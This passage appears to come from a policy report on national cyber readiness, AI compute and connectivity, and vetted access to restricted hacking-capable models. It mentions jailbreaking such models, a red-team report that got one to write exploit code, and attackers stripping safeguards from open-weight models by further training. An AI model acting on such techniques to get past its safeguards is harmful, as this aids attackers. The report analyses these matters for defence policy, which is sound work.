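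Researchers disagree about what leads to a high score. Makridis and Smeets (2019), in *Determinants of cyber readiness*, found that countries were more likely to be ready if they faced a more threatening security environment or depended heavily on computer networks. They found no significant link with GDP or other measures of institutional capacity. By contrast, Calderaro and Craig's results contradict the idea that countries build capacity in response to outside threats.

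The disagreement over income may come partly from the choice of variables. Creese and colleagues used income per person, which can be low even in a country with a high total GDP if its population is large. Income and internet use are also strongly correlated (0.86 in the Oxford sample), so it may be hard to tell which one matters in a study that includes both.

### Index scores, incidents and economic growth

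Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, tested the GCI itself. Their World Bank study asked whether industries that attract more attacks grow faster in countries with higher GCI scores. They divided each economy into six sectors and used the number of publicly disclosed incidents in the United States to estimate how attractive each sector is to attackers. Agriculture had 4 incidents and construction 11, while manufacturing had 173 and the sector containing shops, restaurants and hotels had 237. The researchers then compared growth from 2014 to 2021, leaving out the United States:

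growth of a sector = country effect + sector effect + β × (GCI score × attacks on the sector) + other factors

The country effect covers anything that helps all of a country's industries equally, such as a stable government. The sector effect covers anything that helps one industry equally in every country. With both effects accounted for, β is positive if heavily attacked sectors do relatively better in countries with high GCI scores. The estimated β was positive and statistically significant.

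This design deals with income better than a simple comparison of countries, but not completely. Countries with high GCI scores may also have better ports, schools and internet connections, which probably help factories and hotels more than farms. The researchers tried to correct for this bias with an instrumental variable, a substitute measure that should be unrelated to such hidden factors. But they built it partly from the sectors' growth rates, which they were trying to explain, so the correction is not very convincing. They also didn't measure whether companies in high-scoring countries suffered fewer or less damaging attacks.

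In a separate analysis of countries below the high-income level, the study found that a 1% increase in disclosed incidents was associated with a 0.0138% fall in GDP per person, so a doubling would be associated with a fall of roughly 1%. This result used a University of Maryland database that relies mainly on English-language sources. The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used their own database, built from news in 98 languages.

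Vergara Cobos gives a simpler comparison in the World Bank book. Between 2014 and 2023, the average yearly number of disclosed incidents rose by a factor of 3.1 in countries that started with low commitment, and doubled in those that started with high commitment. Commitment may prevent attacks, but the comparison doesn't separate that explanation from two others. Low-commitment countries may have started with fewer disclosed incidents, and a rise from 10 to 31 is a much higher growth rate than a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Many of them were also bringing people online quickly, which gives attackers more targets whatever the government does.

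The number of reported incidents is also a poor test because better defences can increase it. If a country cut successful attacks from 1,000 a year to 600 but detected half of them instead of a fifth, and victims reported every attack they detected, reported attacks would rise from 200 to 300. High-income countries account for about 70% of the disclosed incidents that Vergara Cobos analysed, although they have higher GCI scores on average.

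A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use outcomes that don't depend on victims noticing or reporting an attack, such as patch lag. It would compare countries with similar incomes to see whether the ones with higher scores patch faster.

### National maturity and people's homes

Albayaydh and Flechais, who work at Oxford and have carried out assessments with the Oxford model, looked at whether the capacity it measures reaches ordinary households. Their September 2026 paper has no new survey and uses existing research on privacy in Jordanian homes and studies from Kenya, China and other countries.

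One of their examples is Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. But a domestic worker there may not know that a camera in the living room sends video to someone's phone, and might have no obvious place to complain. The law could raise Jordan's rating in the Oxford model without changing anything for that worker.

Albayaydh and Flechais also read 15 published reports from Oxford assessments. All 15 discussed gaps in what individuals know about security or privacy, though one matched this theme only in part. Twelve clearly described formal reporting channels that people rarely used, couldn't easily reach or found confusing. Even in Switzerland, users could have trouble finding the right authority. In the Gambia, participants in the assessment did not trust the regulator's hotline as the right place to report a problem. None of the reports distinguished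 the person who controls a household device from the others who live with it.

The method was fairly loose. The researchers used an AI model for a first reading and checked its judgements themselves, but no second person coded the reports independently. They also count nine reports that clearly describe problems with cost or access to technology, but their country-by-country table marks only seven.

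Much of this evidence is about privacy rather than attacks, so it doesn't show that Jordan or Switzerland would handle a ransomware attack badly. The findings on reporting channels are more relevant to defence, because a national response team can't warn others about an attack if victims don't know whom to tell. The reports also show that Oxford's assessors find such problems, at least when someone in the workshops raises them, but a reader who looks only at the final stage will miss them.

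### Whose idea of capability the indices measure

Some critics object to what the indices measure. The researcher Louise Marie Hurel, as summarised by Albayaydh and Flechais, argues that both the Oxford model and the GCI risk entrenching a narrow, technical idea of a capable state, and that donors and richer countries have had too much influence over that idea. A poorer government may then focus on the strategies and agencies that assessors recognise, even if something else would protect its people better.

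This is more likely because, according to Albayaydh and Flechais, the scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars of donor-funded work. *The future of cyber capacity building*, from the EU's foreign policy research institute (EUISS), explains that donor funding can come from foreign ministries, development agencies, cybersecurity authorities and police forces, each with its own interests. It urges funders to follow their partners' priorities, a principle that UN member states have discussed. The standard models may also fit poorly. In Peru, researchers had to rework existing maturity frameworks substantially to suit an incident response team with few resources.

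Rwanda, Kenya and Bangladesh all rank above Canada and Switzerland in the GCI, so the results don't support the crude version of this criticism, that rich countries set the criteria and then score highest on them. A stronger version is that the standard institutions may not be what a country needs most. A small island state might gain more from keeping offline copies of its government records than from writing another strategy.

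Defenders of the indices reply that critics are judging them against a purpose they were never meant to serve. The Oxford centre designed its model, in consultation with more than 200 international experts, to help governments find weaknesses and decide what to fix. Officials and specialists are the people most likely to know what institutions a country has, and bringing them together is an affordable way to assess dozens of countries. Governments also review the ratings and own the final reports. On this view, a model that led a country to set up a useful response team would have succeeded even if its scores never predicted attacks.

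That is a reasonable argument for the reviews, and the detailed reports may well be more useful than any score. But it gives weaker support to the way people use the results. A donor who treats a higher stage as proof that a project made a country safer is assuming that the score measures defence, and the published tests don't support that assumption.

Albayaydh and Flechais suggest adding small practical tests to the existing reviews. In one, researchers would pose as members of the public, try to make a complaint and count the steps it took. Assessors could test a national response team similarly, by sending it a realistic report at two in the morning and timing the reply.

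## Connectivity, computing power and everyday use of AI

To use an AI model, a country's defenders need reliable internet and electricity, chips that can run the model, money to pay for them, and staff who can act on the results. The chips can be on site or in a data centre abroad. A high score on a national index doesn't show that defenders already have all of this. Researchers have good figures for some of these needs, such as internet access, and poor ones for others.

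### Training a model and running one

Comparisons of countries' computing power, or compute, often focus on what it takes to train a frontier model. A defender only has to run a finished model, which takes far less. A common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic is

training = 6 × parameters × tokens in the training data

running = 2 × parameters × tokens the model reads and writes

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Suppose a ministry wants to scan a million lines of code, which come to about 10 million tokens. A model looking for flaws goes over the same code many times, so it might read 200 million tokens in all and write another 10 million. If the developer trained the model on 50 trillion tokens, the training took about 700,000 times as much arithmetic as the scan. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a large model and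 a small one.

A country can be far too poor to build a frontier model and still afford the compute to use one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A hundred servers with eight H100s each would be about 0.005% of that total, and a small national response team would probably struggle to use the full capacity of even one server.

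### Who is online

The most detailed comparison of countries' internet access is the ICT Development Index, in ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026). It scores 159 economies from 0 to 100 on ten indicators covering internet use, phone ownership, mobile coverage, data traffic and prices. Scores average 79 and range from 25 for Burundi to just under 100 for Saudi Arabia. The average is 93 for high-income economies, 83 for upper-middle-income, 69 for lower-middle-income and 42 for low-income.

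In November, ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Most people who are offline have a signal, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost is one obstacle. In the typical least developed country, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% in the typical country worldwide. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also took electricity and computing into account, and found that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI.

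Most of the data in ITU's index are from 2024, and ITU had to estimate a fifth of the values. The index covers 159 economies, down from 170 in the 2024 edition, because fewer countries supply enough official data. Guatemala's score rose by 22% in a year and Pakistan's by 20%, and changes that large may partly reflect revised figures. The index also leaves out internet speed and digital skills. ITU would like to include skills, but only eight countries have given it complete data on them since 2020.

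For cyber defence, a bigger limitation is that the index describes ordinary people's connections, while a national response team needs one good connection to its office. Tanzania scores 36 on the half of the index that covers internet use and adoption, but 78 on the half that covers networks, traffic and prices. Its national team could be well connected even though most Tanzanians are not. National averages can also hide a poorly connected team. In the survey of 16 national response teams, two didn't have reliable internet, so a cloud AI service would be little use to them.

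### Connectivity compared with the GCI

The table sets ITU's 2026 connectivity scores beside the tiers of its 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index.

| GCI tier | Countries in tier | With a connectivity score | Average connectivity score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 45 | 89 | Rwanda, 55 | Saudi Arabia, 100 |
| 2 | 29 | 29 | 86 | Togo, 50 | Malta, 97 |
| 3 | 49 | 43 | 76 | Dem. Rep. of the Congo, 34 | Kuwait, 98 |
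| 4 | 56 | 34 | 70 | Madagascar, 35 | Liechtenstein, 95 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 47 | Burundi, 25 | Maldives, 83 |

Better-connected countries tend to be in higher tiers, but the tiers' ranges of connectivity scores overlap almost completely. Rwanda, Tanzania and Kenya are in Tier 1 with scores between 55 and 61, while New Zealand and Latvia are in Tier 3 with scores of 92 and 95. The averages for the bottom two tiers may be too high, because 30 of their 70 countries, including Haiti, Chad and South Sudan, have no connectivity score. India is the only Tier 1 country without a score.

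ITU made a similar comparison in its 2024 report, arguing that poorly connected countries with many cybersecurity measures are well placed to protect people as they come online, while well-connected countries with few measures risk a less secure internet for people who already depend on it. The second claim is stronger. The Maldives has moved much of its daily life online with very few of the measures on ITU's list, so an attack there could disrupt a lot. The first claim assumes that the measures work, which the GCI doesn't measure. A country as small as Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, also may not need every institution that ITU looks for.

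### Why poor connectivity also reduces exposure

Poor connectivity makes a country harder to defend with AI, but it also gives attackers fewer targets. Attackers on the internet can only reach systems connected to it, and an outage does little harm if nobody depends on the system.

Suppose two countries each have 100 hospitals. In the first, all 100 keep their records on connected computers, and attackers get into five of them in a year. In the second, only ten hospitals are connected, but their defences are so weak that attackers get into three. The second country has fewer hospitals breached, although it is much worse at defence. If it connects its other 90 hospitals without improving security, the number breached each year rises from three to 30.

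In 2022, attackers struck Vanuatu and Albania soon after both governments had moved public services online. A country that uses foreign aid to digitise its ministries quickly could also be attacked soon afterwards, and its connectivity score would rise as it became more exposed.

Some important services can be online even in a country where average connectivity is low. In a poor country, the government, banks and telecoms companies usually go online first. Many Kenyans who rarely browse the web pay for goods through mobile money, which depends on a few companies' computers. Poor connections also make routine defence harder. Someone who spends a large part of their income on data may put off downloading a security update, and a clinic whose connection keeps dropping may not receive one at all.

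### Where the AI chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. These figures come from customs records and data on domestic production. In May 2025, Epoch AI instead added up the performance of known clusters of AI chips and found that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China.

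The two methods agree well on the United States and less well on China, where smuggling makes the total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Counting individual sites is even harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database, built from satellite images and permits, that covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

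Other figures cover more than AI. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but many data centres have few or no AI chips. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that high-income countries hosted 91% of the world's secure internet servers in 2024, and that the United States had 20,000 times as many per person as low-income countries. Those servers mostly run websites, so their number is a better measure of how much of the economy is online than of AI computing power.

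For a defender in a small country, it may matter more whether there are any AI chips nearby. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute looked at what the big cloud companies offer customers in each cloud region, an area where a company runs one or more groups of data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The Decoder gives the number of countries as 32, and Deloitte quotes the researchers as saying 34. The researchers may have updated their count, or the totals may treat territories differently, but on any of these figures more than 150 countries had no AI-capable cloud region.

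*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) distinguishes countries whose chips suit training from countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models. Governments that want to influence how companies develop AI have reason to care about this difference. It matters much less for cyber defence, since a team that scans code or sorts incident reports only needs to run a model.

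The map leaves out a lot. TIME noted that an earlier version omitted chips held by governments, chips that technology companies keep for their own use, and AI chips other than GPUs (the most common type). That version also counted cloud regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen chips looked the same as one with 100,000. A country with no cloud region on the map might still have a university cluster or a local company that could run a model for the national response team.

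The OECD now collects similar data automatically for availability zones, which are smaller units within a region. It puts each zone in one of four tiers according to the best chip it offers. Top-tier zones offer a chip good enough to train models, while third-tier zones can only run them. A single top-tier chip puts the whole zone in the top tier, and the cloud companies don't disclose how many chips they have. The data also don't yet include Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave, so countries that rely on those companies may look worse off than they are.

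A country can host a data centre without controlling it. The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 of the AI-capable regions in the Oxford study, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### When chips abroad are good enough

The location of the chips matters less than these figures might suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own country figures, because customers can use many of the systems through the cloud. A ministry in Fiji can rent chips in a Sydney data centre, send its code there and get the results the same day.

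Distance adds little delay when using a remote AI model. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometres through a fibre-optic cable, while a model may need minutes or hours to work through a large program. Conventional software that blocks malicious traffic has to react within milliseconds, but it normally runs inside the organisation's own network.

The amount of data can be a bigger problem. A million lines of code take up about 40 megabytes, which even a slow line of 10 megabits per second can send in about half a minute. Records of all activity on a large network are much bigger. An organisation that produces a terabyte of them a day would need a line of more than 90 megabits per second to send them abroad as fast as they accumulate. Where connections are slow or expensive, the organisation would have to filter the records locally first, which might remove traces of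 an attack.

Some countries could also lose their connection entirely. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke the only cable linking Tonga to the rest of the world, and repairs took about five weeks. During such a break, most attackers abroad can't get in, but malware already inside the network keeps running, and defenders would have to deal with it without their AI service. Power cuts have the same effect on a much smaller scale and happen far more often. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply among the obstacles to using AI in developing economies.

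Even when a country's connection is good enough to use chips abroad, its law may forbid government agencies to send incident reports or police records there. Building a data centre at home doesn't fully solve this if a foreign company runs it, because the United States, China and several other countries have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The supplier's government may also restrict who can use the most capable models.

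Few countries could avoid all of this by producing everything themselves. The American think tank Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government would list its foreign dependencies, spread them across several suppliers and partners, and insist on technical standards that let it switch suppliers. For a national response team, this could mean contracts with two AI companies in different countries and a smaller model on its own computer for emergencies. The approach reduces the damage if one supplier drops out, but it does little to help a country with only one internet cable.

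### Which countries use AI most

Figures on actual use come mainly from AI companies. Microsoft publishes the widest set, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with news reports of second-quarter results. "Global North" broadly means the richer countries.

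| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| January–March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening and wrote that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in late 2025, which is true in percentage points. Relative to each group's starting level, use grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the South is falling behind only slightly by that measure. Growth in both groups may be faster than the table suggests, because the later periods are half as long as the earlier ones and give people less time to try a product once.

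In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, according to a Thai news report by InfoQuest (2026). The Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (IT之家, 2026) gives 70.1%, but this matches Microsoft's first-quarter figure and may be a mistake. Singapore was second with 64.3%. The United States, which has most of the chips, was only 21st with 33.0%. South Africa was 46th in the first quarter with 23.1%, according to IT-Online. Thailand reached only 13.4% in the second quarter, although it is in Tier 1 of the GCI and has a connectivity score of 92.

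Language may explain some of the differences in AI use. Microsoft found that, after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in places such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from. Language could also affect cyber defence, because a response team has to publish warnings that local hospital staff can read, and a model that writes poor Lao would be less help with that.

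Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own products, and scales up that data to allow for differences in devices and internet access. The results are probably least reliable where few people use those products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are more uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Other developers, including Anthropic, publish country figures for their own models, but those leave out people who use only competitors' models. Any company's data can also place users in the wrong country if they use a virtual private network or, in the case of businesses, reach a model through a rented server abroad.

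The main limitation of these figures is that they provide almost no information about security work. A country could reach 70% because students use chatbots for homework, even if its power company has never used AI to scan its code. The nine organisations in the British government's pilot would make no visible difference to Britain's national figure. High use does suggest that people can get and pay for AI products, and that a response team could hire staff who have used them. Low use is a weaker sign, because a dozen specialists with good tools could do a lot for a small country where hardly anyone else uses AI.

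### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that can't get a restricted model, or doesn't want to depend on a foreign service, can download an open-weight model without anyone's approval. Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. A team could run it on a computer with no internet connection, so incident reports would stay confidential and the model would still work during a cable break.

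The best of these models come from Chinese companies and, in late 2026, are some months behind the best closed ones. At the pace of progress AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind could complete hacking tasks only about two-fifths as long as those the best models could. That gap might be decisive in a long, difficult job such as tracing an intruder through a large network. It may matter little for scanning code, since many models close to the frontier performed about equally well at this in the British pilot.

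The main hardware requirement is memory, because all of a model's parameters normally have to fit on the chips:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

Models often use two bytes per parameter, but engineers can compress them to one byte or half a byte with some loss of quality. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, needs 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes and 16 at half a byte, so the compressed version would fit on a good desktop computer. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo matches Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size, on several benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it would find software flaws as well as Grok 4 does. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte. That would take seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each, though in practice a team would buy a server with eight.

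Small models may still be good enough for much of the routine work in cyber defence. The World Bank argues that developing economies can gain most from affordable AI that they adapt to particular tasks and local languages. Such AI would be better suited to sorting incident reports or translating a warning than to searching an operating system for unknown flaws.

Teams that can't buy a server can rent one or pay a cloud company to run the open model for them. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), American cloud infrastructure already gives Chinese models a way to spread. Renting makes a team depend again on a foreign company and a working internet cable, although the team can still move the same model to another supplier.

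Attackers can use open-weight models just as freely. They can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and no developer can close their account. The NCSC has linked the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 partly to cheap open models. Defenders have the advantage of holding their own systems' source code and knowing how their networks fit together, but they benefit only if they use the models and fix the flaws they find. If neither side had open-weight models, a hospital with no security staff would probably be safer than it is now.

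### What it might cost to scan a million lines of code

Suppose a national team scans a million lines of government code each week, taking a different system each time. As before, each scan takes 200 million tokens of reading and 10 million of writing. AI companies change their prices often, so the ones here are round assumptions. The paid frontier model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written:

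200 × $5 + 10 × $25 = $1,250

A cloud company offers the open model for $0.50 and $2, which comes to $120. The team could instead buy a server for $300,000 and use it for four years. With $13,000 a year for electricity, that costs $88,000 a year, or about $1,700 per weekly scan, before paying anyone to maintain it.

People then have to check what the model finds. Suppose the paid model reports 100 possible flaws, of which 50 are real, while the open model reports 200, of which 40 are real. Each possible flaw takes an hour to check.

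| | Paid frontier model | Open model in the cloud | Open model on own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $1,250 | $120 | $1,700 |
| Hours of checking | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Real flaws found | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Total if staff cost $30 an hour | $4,250 | $6,120 | $7,700 |
| Total if staff cost $5 an hour | $1,750 | $1,120 | $2,700 |

When staff earn $30 an hour, the paid model is the cheapest choice because it wastes less of their time. At $5 an hour, the open model in the cloud costs less, even per real flaw ($28 compared with $35). These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, the British pilot spent about £32 on tokens per finding, more than twice the figure used here for the paid model, and at that rate the open model would compare more favourably. If the open model were as accurate as the paid one, it would be cheaper at any wage.

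A shortage of qualified staff may limit teams more than wages do. Checking the open model's 200 findings a week would take five people working full time, compared with two or three for the paid model. Most of the 16 national teams in the survey were short of qualified staff, and at least some could not find five such people at any wage they could afford. In the example, a team with one qualified person can check 40 findings a week, which would turn up 20 real flaws with the paid model and eight with the open one.

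## Who has been allowed to use restricted AI models

A national response team with a good internet connection, enough money and qualified staff still can't use the strongest hacking models unless the developers approve the team. Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied these models only to users they have vetted. In June, the US government briefly overrode Anthropic's choice of users.

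### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any machine running it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to makers of important software so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

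The company named itself and 11 other organisations as participants, with the others all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. The only known user outside the United States in the first weeks was Britain's AISI, which tests models and doesn't defend networks.

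On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It did not present this figure as a minimum, but choosing partners by the number of people at risk favours multinational companies. An attack on Rwanda's power company, however severe, could not affect 100 million people, because the country has about 14 million.

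Anthropic told IDM, an Australian trade publication, "We're not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly." The best available list is in the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, which, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, names 14 new countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It also names some of the organisations, including Samsung, NATO, Euroclear and Swift. The last two are Belgian companies that handle payments and securities for banks worldwide.

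The 14 countries' scores in the Global Cybersecurity Index don't explain why they got access. Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland are on the list despite being below Tier 1, while none of the five Tier 1 countries in ITU's Africa region is. All but India and Switzerland are American allies. That may reflect politics, but many of the 14 also have large banks and technology companies, so the list alone is not enough to tell which factor mattered more.

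### OpenAI's trusted-access scheme

OpenAI objected to limiting such abilities to "a very small group of approved partners", in a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026). It wanted to vet more defenders so that they could move faster than attackers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published on 7 May 2026, describes three levels of access. Anyone can use the ordinary GPT-5.5. Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks can join Trusted Access for Cyber, where the same model refuses fewer of their security requests. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest.

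OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for code that exploits the flaw, the ordinary model refuses and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions instead. For a user with trusted access, the model writes the exploit, which a defender can use to confirm that a patch works. Of the three levels, only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the exploit on a live system.

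According to OpenAI, the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber is more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. A team without approval therefore has the same underlying model but can't use it for some tasks. Organisations outside Project Glasswing were worse off in April because they couldn't use Mythos Preview at all.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

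At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. It was nearly 3 am on Saturday in Delhi when the order arrived, and a security team there that relied on Fable 5 had no chance to prepare.

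The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

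Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit code. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to require a clear and fair process.

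If Anthropic's tests were right, the order took a useful model away from defenders without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. But the technical details come mostly from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in restoring access to its models. The government's letter gave no specifics to compare them with.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Foreign partners and some American ones still lacked access to Mythos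 5, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore it.

Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often. It promised to give the government early access to new models for testing and to share information about jailbreaks quickly.

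The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and at least some partners kept it throughout, according to the technology news site Techzine. Access varied even among American agencies. CISA, which leads the defence of civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after JPMorganChase (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July it was reportedly using the model to check government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). Meanwhile, parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

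The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A foreign government that relies on an American model, even a public one, now has to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off its access overnight.

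### How the European Union got access

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for a Mythos model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing that month, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the European Commission its own cyber model in May and began contacting member states, according to the privacy association IAPP.

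Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Financial Times soon reported that ENISA had been "given access", but an ENISA official said the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still negotiating the terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic could gain to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The export controls then interrupted this process.

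On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5. ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had been using the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September, so ENISA waited about a week for it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

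ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI did not have it either, according to an insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Early access to one model evidently doesn't guarantee access to the next. Because ENISA waited three months, reports of access in June are weak evidence that anyone was using the model then. Other partners may have waited just as long or never started using it.

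The EU has tried to make access more predictable. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026), the European Commission promises a "blueprint" to help European organisations get advanced models and a secure platform for testing them. In the meantime, it advises organisations to start using the AI already available, including open-source models.

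### India's request

No Indian organisation was in the first group. In April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman confirmed that officials were discussing access with Anthropic and the US administration, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, also wrote to Anthropic asking it to include Indian companies.

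The June expansion included fewer than ten Indian organisations, and none of the big Indian IT companies. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reports officials saying that the government would get a preview of the model through public bodies, possibly including CERT-In, the national response team. The export controls followed about a week later, and it is unclear how many of these bodies later used Mythos.

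Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reports that Indian authorities barred banks from using the model. A country can therefore ask for a restricted model and still keep some of its own defenders from using it.

### The terms in December 2026

On 6 October, Anthropic made access much easier to apply for by opening three tiers to security teams. It moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

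| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

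All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for security work. The tiers differ by type of work, not by country. The Defense Access tier covers most of what a national response team does. To get it, a team has to prove its identity, describe its work and confirm that it has certain security controls, such as logins that need more than a password.

By default, organisations may use the models only on their own code and systems, and need separate approval to do security work for others. A national response team does most of its work for others, so it will probably need this approval to scan a hospital's software, for example. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, which would be too late in an emergency, so a team should apply in advance.

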